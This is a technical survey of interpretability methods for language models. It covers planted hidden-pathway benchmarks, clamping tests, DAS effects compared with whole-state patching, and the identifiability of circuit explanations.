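The experiments used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. One is subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the model must continue a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The experiments included only prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference of more than 1.

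A planted unit reads the input x to an MLP layer after the edited site, at the final token position, and computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

where u is a vector of length 1. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers do not change. Suppose that u · x never exceeds 2.0 on these prompts and has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that b is 2.2. An edit that pushes u · x to 2.7 switches the unit on. It exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation, and Liu and Chen scaled most of the units so that this moves the logit difference by about 3.

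Each modified model has 24 planted units. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by going too far in a natural direction. The others read directions in which natural activations hardly vary, similar to the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. There are four families of pathway, which differ in how the units affect the output:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly to the scores of output tokens.
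- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three families are unit-visible, meaning that at least some individual units take values they never take on natural inputs.

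To label an intervention, Liu and Chen run it with the pathways on and again with them off. They call it a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the intended answer only with the pathways on. A looser label, pathway-dominated, applies if the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference. If the logit difference is +3 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, both labels apply. If it is +3 with them on and +1 with them off, only the looser label applies, because the intervention succeeds either way.

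The benchmark covers about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and several versions of DAS. Many of the edits were deliberately too strong, with mean differences multiplied by up to 5 and DAS edits by up to 4, so the benchmark contains more extreme edits than a typical study would.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of an answer depends on unnatural activity in later layers. It requires only the model and a set of unlabeled natural prompts.

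1. For each possible answer, the researcher runs natural prompts that produce it and records the range of every later MLP neuron at the final position. The range extends from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. She runs the model with the edit and notes its answer and its logit difference, LD.
3. She repeats the edited run but clamps every later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A neuron above its range drops to the upper limit, and a neuron within its range keeps its value. She does this layer by layer, so each layer responds to the clamped values before it. The result is LD_clamped.
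4. She computes

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD| on natural prompts

Suppose the edit produces a logit difference of +5, clamping reduces it to −1, and the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts is 4. Then HPC is (5 − (−1))/4 = 1.5, so the part of the edit's effect that relied on unnatural activity is 1.5 times the natural median. Divergence in the null space does not affect the later neurons, so it adds nothing to HPC.

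In the ReLU circuit, the same clamping reveals the problem with the first edit but not the second. The third unit is always 0 in class A, so clamping resets it to 0 and removes the first edit's entire score. The second edit leaves every unit within its class A range, so clamping changes nothing.

Liu and Chen therefore tried several versions. The loose version clamps every neuron, as described above. The strict version clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs. The local version projects each layer's activations onto the main directions in which the 30 nearest natural activations vary, then clamps them. The local version can detect some unnatural combinations of activations even when each neuron is within its range.

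### How well each test finds wrong-mechanism successes

Liu and Chen score each test by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, genuine successes tend to be scored as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

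The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the four models and two tasks. "Grant procedure" is Liu and Chen's version of the classification procedure described earlier. "Downstream distance" measures how unusual the later MLP activations are when they are not clamped.

| Test | Unit-visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
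| Local-PCA residual at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Downstream distance | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, strict | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, loose | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, local | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual performed below chance for every model and every family. The edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can be enough to change the answer by triggering a pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit.

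A researcher usually wants to know whether to trust an edit that succeeded, and the local-PCA residual was often misleading for that purpose. Distances like this one look more useful when failed interventions are included. Over all interventions, the residual had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for finding pathway-dominated ones.

This is a problem for tools that classify divergence by distance and effect size. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for interpreting reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. It then calls the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. This test would reject a genuine success that requires a large move, and it could miss a small edit that triggers a hidden pathway. The distance threshold is also too low for long vectors. In the earlier example with 768 independent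 coordinates, a typical natural activation is about 28 from the mean.

HPC scores high on unit-visible pathways partly because of how the test is constructed. For the silent family, clamping a planted unit to its natural range switches the unit off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the three unit-visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the informative test.

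On pathways where every neuron stays within its range, the loose version scored 0.94 on the agreement task in GPT-2 but between 0.39 and 0.70 for every other combination of model and task. The local version did better in both Pythia models (0.73–0.85) and on the agreement task in Qwen (0.85). But on the gender task, the local version was close to chance in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48), so no version is reliable on these pathways.

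An example from Grant and colleagues shows why this case is hard. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and suppose that h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs, so that they cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output is again −1. The edit reproduces the source's output exactly, and every coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the network normally gets this output from h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think that perfectly balanced coordinates are unlikely in practical models. Liu and Chen's in-range pathways do not require exact balance, but how often anything similar develops during training is unknown.

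The headline range of 0.82 to 1.00 also depends on Liu and Chen's averaging, which gives equal weight to each configuration (a combination of model, task, site, pathway and random seed). When they pooled the interventions instead, the loose version scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-2's unit-visible gender pathways. Part of this drop may come from the pooling method, which ranks scores within each configuration even though some configurations contain many more wrong-mechanism successes than others.

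Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on different hardware reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and loose HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over the three seeds used for each larger model were steadier, and loose HPC beat the local-PCA residual for every unit-visible family.

### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

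An intervention optimised for its effect on the output is more likely to work through a hidden pathway than one that copies a natural activation. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models and counted the successes that were pathway-dominated. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This restriction excludes most of the genuine signal, so a success is more likely to come from somewhere else. The table gives the range over the three unit-visible families.

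| Model | DAS, gender: share of successes | DAS, agreement: share of successes | Restricted DAS, gender: success rate | Restricted DAS, gender: share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | almost 100% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS successes were pathway-dominated, so a high IIA in these models would be weak evidence of how they normally choose a pronoun. This supports Makelov and colleagues' argument that a search can find a dormant pathway. The evidence now includes larger models and labels for individual interventions.

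The figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary research, because Liu and Chen made the pathways strong and placed them where edits could reach them. Results for agreement were much lower, especially in GPT-2, which they attribute to a stronger natural signal. In-range pathways were also harder for DAS to exploit, accounting for 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task. The percentages also use the looser label, so some of these edits would have succeeded without the pathways.

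Restricted DAS gave a less clear result for agreement in the Pythia models. It succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples with unit-visible pathways, but only 20% to 51% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Many of the other successes probably used genuine information about grammatical number that lies outside the excluded directions. Success in a restricted subspace is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the edit used a hidden pathway.

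### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

The counterfactual latent loss from the previous section pulls the edited activation itself toward natural ones. Liu and Chen instead add a penalty on later MLP activations while DAS searches for a direction. The penalty is 5 times the average relative distance between those activations and the subspace that natural activations of the intended class occupy.

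On GPT-2's gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that were pathway-dominated from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so with the penalty, DAS could usually change the pronoun through GPT-2's own computation.

The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. The method's success rate fell from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways but only from 52.5% to 41% with silent pathways, and in both cases every remaining success was still pathway-dominated. Penalising the alternative does not make a search's successes trustworthy if the search cannot reach the genuine signal.

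These experiments covered only GPT-2, with the edit in layer 2 and the pathways in layer 4. A similar penalty might work less well if a pathway's activity stays within the natural subspace.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways they had not planted. They ran interventions on the original models and counted the successful ones whose loose HPC was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. They also included the IOI task for three of the models.

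The share was at most 0.8% for every model and task with whole-state patches, mean-difference edits, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. The local-PCA residual at the edited site was almost uncorrelated with HPC, so divergence at the site rarely accompanied reliance on unnatural neuron values later.

Restricted DAS gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. It succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the top principal component and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues.

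Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on agreement had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on gender. All of these cases came from edits at the final token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced 2 such cases in 808 successes. The strict version flagged none of them, so the edits drove normally active neurons outside their usual ranges rather than switching on idle ones.

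Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off, so the cases cannot confirm the mechanism. About two thirds of the Qwen candidates also exceeded 1 under a version that projects activations onto a broader natural subspace before clamping, and about half did under the local version. The final-token site had three random seeds, so all 49 cases came from at most three configurations and aren't 49 independent results.

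An HPC above 1 also doesn't mean the answer depends on unnatural activity. For example, if an edit produces a logit difference of 10, clamping reduces it to 5, and the typical margin is 4, the HPC is 1.25, but the answer stays the same. In a small experiment with hijack pathways in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 283 of 447 successes had an HPC above 1, but only 116 were wrong-mechanism successes. The candidates in Qwen2.5-7B had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site, so some of their answers might also survive clamping.

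Similar caution applies to the low rates for standard interventions. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unnatural combinations of neurons.

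### Pathways outside the test's reach

HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the final token position, not attention heads, and it can miss a pathway that acts at another position. This may be a serious gap, because Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS in unmodified models can change the output, mostly by altering attention, at sites where copying the whole activation has no significant effect. Liu and Chen also analysed only every second MLP layer after the edit in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they could have missed activity in the layers between.

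Clamping is itself an intervention, and later layers may compensate for the clamped neurons, which is called self-repair. If they do, HPC can be an inaccurate measure of how much the original answer depended on those neurons. However, no whole-state patch had an HPC above 1 in any unmodified model, which suggests that clamping by itself does little damage when the copied activation is natural.

The natural ranges come from the same kind of templated prompts as the interventions, so HPC could flag activity that is unusual only for the templates. A researcher can reduce this risk by estimating the ranges from a broader sample of text, but wider ranges also make HPC more likely to miss a hidden pathway. No independent group appears to have replicated the benchmark or tested HPC on other tasks.

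## Comparing a learned intervention with copying the whole state

Liu and Chen's clamping test measures what an edit does in later layers. Whole-state patching is a simpler comparison at the edited site, in which the researcher copies the complete activation from the source run and measures how much the output changes. It involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that site. Patching along a learned direction copies only part of the same activation, but it often has the larger effect in published results.

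### Parts that score higher than the whole

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods for finding a direction, using 29 grammatical tasks. They patched along each direction and measured how far this shifted the logit difference toward the source sentence's answer. A method's score is this shift at the best position in each layer, averaged over the layers. In Pythia-14M, DAS scored 3.94 and whole-state patching 1.40. In Pythia-31M, the scores were 5.82 and 2.44.

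In one task, DAS had a large effect on a distinction the model barely makes. The task tests whether a model continues "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever" and switches to "never" when "The" replaces "No". Pythia-14M got this right only 38% of the time. Whole-state patching scored 0.10, while DAS scored 5.50.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates positive from negative movie reviews. In Pythia-1.4B, their DAS direction scored 109.8% and a direction from a logistic-regression probe scored 71.1%, on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100%.

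Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS owed much of its lead to seeing the model's outputs during training. They retrained each method to produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she", and subtracted the resulting score from the original one. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95 and linear probes 3.42 before the subtraction. Afterward, DAS fell to 2.48, below the probes' 3.79. This control corrects the score for a whole task, but it doesn't show how much of the effect at one layer and position the network would have produced without the training.

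### The total effect and complete cuts

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching to answer that question. Let z be the logit of the source sentence's answer minus the logit of the base sentence's answer. The total effect is the change in z when the researcher replaces the whole input:

T = z(source run) − z(base run)

In the earlier example with "key" and "keys", the logit difference was −4 on the base sentence and +4 on the source, so T = 8. Let G be the effect of whole-state patching at a site, and e the effect of a learned direction at the same site.

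G must equal T at some sites, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call complete cuts. One kind consists of all token positions in one layer, provided the two sentences have the same length and line up. The other is the readout, the residual stream after the last layer at the last position. Everything the model computes after a complete cut depends on the activations there, so replacing all of them with the source run's activations produces the source run's output.

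A single position in a middle layer is not a complete cut, because later layers also use the other positions. In a movie review where both the adjective and the verb change, copying either word's activation at an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer. G can also be larger than T at such a site. In Pythia-410M, copying the activations of both words at layer 15 moved the answer by 121.7% of T, although no single input corresponds to that mixture of two runs. A learned direction should therefore be compared with G at its own site.

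Tigges and colleagues' code patched their direction at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut. A score of 109.8% there means patching the direction changed the answer more than switching the review did.

### When a part exceeds the whole

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and w the gradient of z with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that curvature is ignored, adding a vector v to the activation changes z by w · v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, and patching along a unit vector d adds only the part of Δ that lies along d. The effects are

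G ≈ w · Δ

e ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

If the researcher splits Δ into orthogonal parts, their effects add up to G. The part along d can therefore have a larger effect than G only if the rest of Δ moves the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved this for any number of dimensions and checked their first-order results with the proof assistant Lean.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the input changes only the first coordinate but the output depends on both. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, at (0.924, 0.383).

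| What the researcher copies | Change in the activation | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along the best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Everything else | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs don't differ there. The remainder has a negative effect only because it undoes this movement. Nothing in the network counteracts the first coordinate. The best direction has a larger effect than (1, 0) but matches the change in the input less closely.

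If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that the input changes, so whole-state patching has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state, which changes the output by 0.5. This is the two-dimensional illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, on a different scale.

For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction is

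½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and G is positive, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times G. The factor is 1.21 at 45° and 3.38 at 80°. Patching along Δ or w gives exactly G, and patching along any direction strictly between them gives more than G.

### What the training objective rewards

DAS's objective determines whether it ends up at one of these inflated effects. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the source sentence's answer. If "are" and "is" are the only possible answers, a patch that brings the logit difference to +4, the source sentence's own value, has a loss of 0.018, while one that overshoots to +9 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore keeps increasing the logit difference past the source's value. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an objective effect-seeking. Tigges and colleagues' objective, which maximises the logit difference directly,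 is also effect-seeking.

A target-aimed objective is lowest when the effect e equals a chosen target T. With the squared error (e − T)² and T = 8, the patch to +4 has a loss of 0, and the patch to +9 has a loss of 25. Methods such as probes and mean differences belong to neither group because they choose a direction without running the intervention.

CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the same patch as DAS but compares the model's full next-token distribution with the source run's. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, so it penalizes overshooting the source. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, the target is still a whole distribution rather than the size of one effect, so CDAS can end up above or below T.

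### Fourteen models at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS with different losses from the same starting directions to isolate the effect of the objective. They tested fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts about places and people, and IOI. They excluded combinations of model and task that had too few test sentences or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

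At the readout, at least one single direction had an effect clearly above T in 1,124 of these cases, and cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of them. The median effect of cross-entropy DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When the training loss was instead the squared difference from T, the effect was typically within 3.0% of T. The median effect of CDAS was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, depending on the model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T.

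The geometry explains most of the excess. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the readout gradient was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a largest effect of about 3.3 times T. The angle computed from the training pairs alone predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. This comparison does not include Gemma-2-9B.

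A change of noun could also have lowered G. Some CausalGym pairs differ in the noun itself as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"), and the different noun might counteract the effect of number on the verb. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

Testing on held-out sentences did not remove the excess either. On IOI prompts built from new templates with two names, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. This weakens the argument that good results on new pairs are enough to validate a direction, because an excess shared by all pairs will carry over to new ones. When the test sentences were constructed differently, the excess often disappeared, mostly because no direction from the training pairs could exceed T there.

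Larger models also allowed a larger excess. Within three model families, the largest possible effect relative to T grew by a median of 24–41% per task from the smallest of three sizes to the largest. The effect of cross-entropy DAS grew by 16–29%.

### Cases that go against the rule

Cross-entropy does not always overshoot. Of the 28 cases where it failed to exceed T although some direction could, 27 came from tasks about words like "ever", which need a negative word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. The base sentence's answer in these tasks was always "ever", and the models gave it a median probability of 0.003 to 0.006. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that word's logit equals the word's probability, so training put almost no pressure on the logit to fall, even though lowering it accounted for most of the largest possible effect.

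The IOI task with twenty names is a different kind of exception. Its prompts contrast more than forty pairs of names, and cross-entropy DAS with one direction reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times T. A simple example shows how one direction can fall short. Suppose that one pair of prompts changes only the first coordinate, another changes only the second, and the output depends on whichever coordinate changed. Copying both coordinates gives an average effect of 1, but no single direction can give more than 0.5. With 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded T on the twenty-name task in every case, so the low score with one direction did not mean that the method was safe from inflation.

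The first-order formula itself failed in Gemma-2-9B. The model squeezes its final logits into a limited range, and on 47 of 71 tasks the largest measured effect exceeded the largest predicted effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the squeezing step, this happened on none of the tasks.

### Inside the network

Most published experiments patch one position in a middle layer, where G has no fixed value. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G in every second layer of the six smallest models, at 18,221 sites that the change in the input could affect. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites (90%), typically by 0.14 times T.

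Copying the whole state at one site may have little effect because a second position also has to change. The researchers therefore also calculated G*, which is either the effect of copying the site alone or the effect the site adds when they also copy one other position in the same layer. They chose whichever was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in its best context. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route. The DAS effects there were mostly small, with a median of 0.04T and 90% below 0.43T. A map of DAS effects would still mark these sites as places where the model handles the property, although copying the source run's whole state there gives no support for that.

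Using T as the target for the squared error does not solve the problem inside the network, because a single site usually carries only part of T. With that target, DAS exceeded G by about as much as it did with cross-entropy, and it was off-route at 4,354 sites. CDAS was off-route at 3,720 sites. CDAS is trained to match the source run's final output, so it can also learn to produce an effect where the network has none.

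When the squared error used each site's own G as its target, the learned effects ended up close to G, which is partly a result of that choice of target. Untrained directions are better evidence. Across all sites outside the IOI tasks, the mean difference between the two classes gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient gave 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. The inflation therefore comes from where a direction points, and training a direction for its effect is one way to get an inflated result.

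### Freezing attention

Much of the excess inside the network arises because later attention heads attend to different positions. A head's attention to a position depends on a score that it computes from the activation there. If a is the gradient of that score, whole-state patching changes the score by about a · Δ, which is zero when the head does not respond to the difference between the two inputs. Patching along a direction halfway between a and Δ can still raise the score by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖, by the same arithmetic as in the example with w = (0, 1). The head then copies information from a position that would otherwise have received little attention.

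To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention patterns fixed at their values from the base run. Whole-state patching lost 10% of its summed effect. DAS lost 39% of its summed effect, 58% of its excess over G, and 75% of its effect at the off-route sites.

Freezing attention typically removed 57–72% of the DAS effect on tasks about words like "ever" and on questions that leave a gap later in the sentence, but only 16–26% on agreement. For an agreement example such as "The keys near the cabinet", most of the learned effect would therefore remain, including any excess that comes from the geometry at the site.

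### The published scores again

Across the nine Pythia sizes in CausalGym, the typical DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps in six models and measured whole-state patching at the positions where DAS scored highest. Whole-state patching did about as well there as at its own best positions, so almost all of the gap came from DAS scoring higher at the same positions rather than finding better ones.

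They also found that Arora and colleagues' released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, an error that affects 19 of the 29 tasks. In the five models they re-ran, correcting it raised the score for mean differences from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. The error had therefore made these simpler methods look worse than they were. DAS, the only method trained to increase the effect, stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score and was still the only one clearly above it.

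Whole-state patching mostly supported CausalGym's account of how information moves through Pythia-1B. In sentences beginning with "No" or "The", it confirmed that the signal passes from the first word to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. But at the first word in layers 6 to 8, DAS gave an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times T, while whole-state patching gave at most 0.06. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

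The sentiment result is weaker evidence of an excess. The published figure is 109.8%, where 100% is the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran Tigges and colleagues' code with three starting directions and got 114.7% in Pythia-1.4B, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. The test sets had only 22 to 28 prompts per model, so the published figure could easily have come out below 100%.

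Researchers who report only IIA may miss the problem. A patch to +4 and a patch to +9 both make the model choose "are", so IIA counts each as one success. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded T.

### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure G* at the same site, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut, use T.
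2. Report e divided by G*. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is clearly above zero but G* is not, don't use e as evidence that the model uses the site.

In each case, the researcher also repeats the learned patch with attention frozen. The whole check requires at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradient computation.

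They applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B and reviews of the form "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review replaces the adjective and the verb with negative words, so the answer should change from "great" to "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, the network passes on some sentiment, but only about a tenth of the total effect (G* was 0.102, with an interval of 0.093 to 0.110). DAS had an effect of 0.86 times T there, 8.5 times as large as the reference, which on its own would suggest that the verb carries most of the sentiment. With attention frozen, the DAS effect fell to 0.09, so nearly all of the rest depended on changes in attention.

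Step 3 applies at the second "I" of the same review in layer 16, where DAS had an effect of 0.048 and G* was at most 0.0004.

### How far the reference can be trusted

The check compares the sizes of two effects, so a misleading direction can pass it. In the example with w = (1, 1), patching along w adds (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of exactly 1, the same as patching the whole activation, although half of the edit is along a coordinate that the input never changes. The illusory direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network also matches the whole-state effect exactly. Conversely, patching the residual-stream direction that they considered genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, which would count as an excess under the check.

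An excess can also come from a real signal. Suppose that Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1), so the input changes both coordinates and the network uses them in opposite ways. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, but copying the first coordinate alone has an effect of 2. The remainder has an effect of −1 because the model has a second signal that opposes the first, as with the IOI heads that lower the correct name's score. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. The net effect is enough to measure how much the site contributes to the answer, but a researcher who wants to know which signals the site contains needs to look at the parts separately.

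The reference can also miss interactions between sites, because G* allows for only one other position in the same layer. If the model changes its answer only when three positions change together, G* could be near zero at each of them, and the check would wrongly count a learned effect there as off-route. The experiments also copied only the last token of each phrase, so they could miss information stored in earlier tokens.

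The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the readout. DAS exceeded the largest predicted effect at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the predicted excess ranked sites only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. This does not affect the comparison between e and G*, because both are measured by running the model.

For someone who only wants to control the output, a larger effect may be an advantage, since the output really does move further. A patch along one direction also never changes the activation by more than the natural difference Δ, unlike the oversized steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested. But if the aim is to make the model respond as it would to the source sentence, overshooting is an error and T is a better target. Tanyel and Ayvaz also raise the possibility that an edit trained to suppress harmful behaviour could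 work through a route the model does not normally use and leave the original route intact. They did not test this, because their experiments patched activations between pairs of inputs, and only in models without instruction tuning.

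## Ruling out other explanations that pass the same test

Two different explanations can both pass all the checks described so far. Better sentences would have separated the nearest-noun rule from the subject rule, but some rival explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention that the test allows. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. Similarly, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researcher's criteria. To test for this, they counted the explanations that met the criteria in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

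### Counting the explanations of a small network

The first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation had to state which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network combines and which units implement them.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues removed units and connections in every possible way, ran what was left as a separate network, and kept each circuit that made no errors. They then listed every way to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fit the activations on ordinary inputs. They found 85 circuits without errors, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

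The other search started from algorithms, as DAS does. The researchers wrote XOR as a formula and looked for units that behave like the formula's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two formulas but found 159 ways to match steps to units with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula. They therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score which algorithm the network uses or where it runs.

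The paper also lists the 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. Two of these readings assign the same gates to two units in the second hidden layer and differ only in the last step. In reading 1, the output is the opposite of the first unit and doesn't depend on the second. In reading 2, the output is 1 only if the first unit is 0 and the second is 1.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output in reading 1 | Output in reading 2 |
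|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readings disagree only when both units are 0, and no input produces that state. A researcher could create it by copying the first unit's activation from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 1). The network's response would distinguish the readings, but only in that unnatural state. If she uses only combinations of activations that occur naturally, she can't tell the two readings apart.

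Other readings of this circuit assign different logic gates to the same unit. In reading 1, one unit in the first hidden layer computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). In reading 13, the first unit computes NOR and the second computes NAND. Both readings fit because each unit's activation is high when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The first unit computes NAND if the boundary between "0" and "1" is at −0.003, and NOR if it is at 0.321. An explanation that allowed the unit three values would avoid this ambiguity.

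The totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. Four formulas fit the second network, but two, ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)), are rewritings of each other and use the same units. The ambiguity about location is more serious, because the step A ∨ B fits two different units equally well. The searches also missed some explanations, such as circuit readings in which several units together represent one gate.

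Wider networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Training to a lower loss made little difference.

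Nobody can run such a search on a language model, but one test suggests that the problem is not limited to logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest circuit could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject another explanation.

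### An alignment map that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only over rotations of the activation, but the theory behind it allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that unless this function is restricted, the test provides no information about which algorithm the network uses.

They call the function an alignment map, φ. It takes the place of the rotation in DAS, and its inverse, φ⁻¹, turns the edited coordinates back into an activation. The theorem says that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some φ gives an IIA of 100%, provided that five assumptions hold:

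- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

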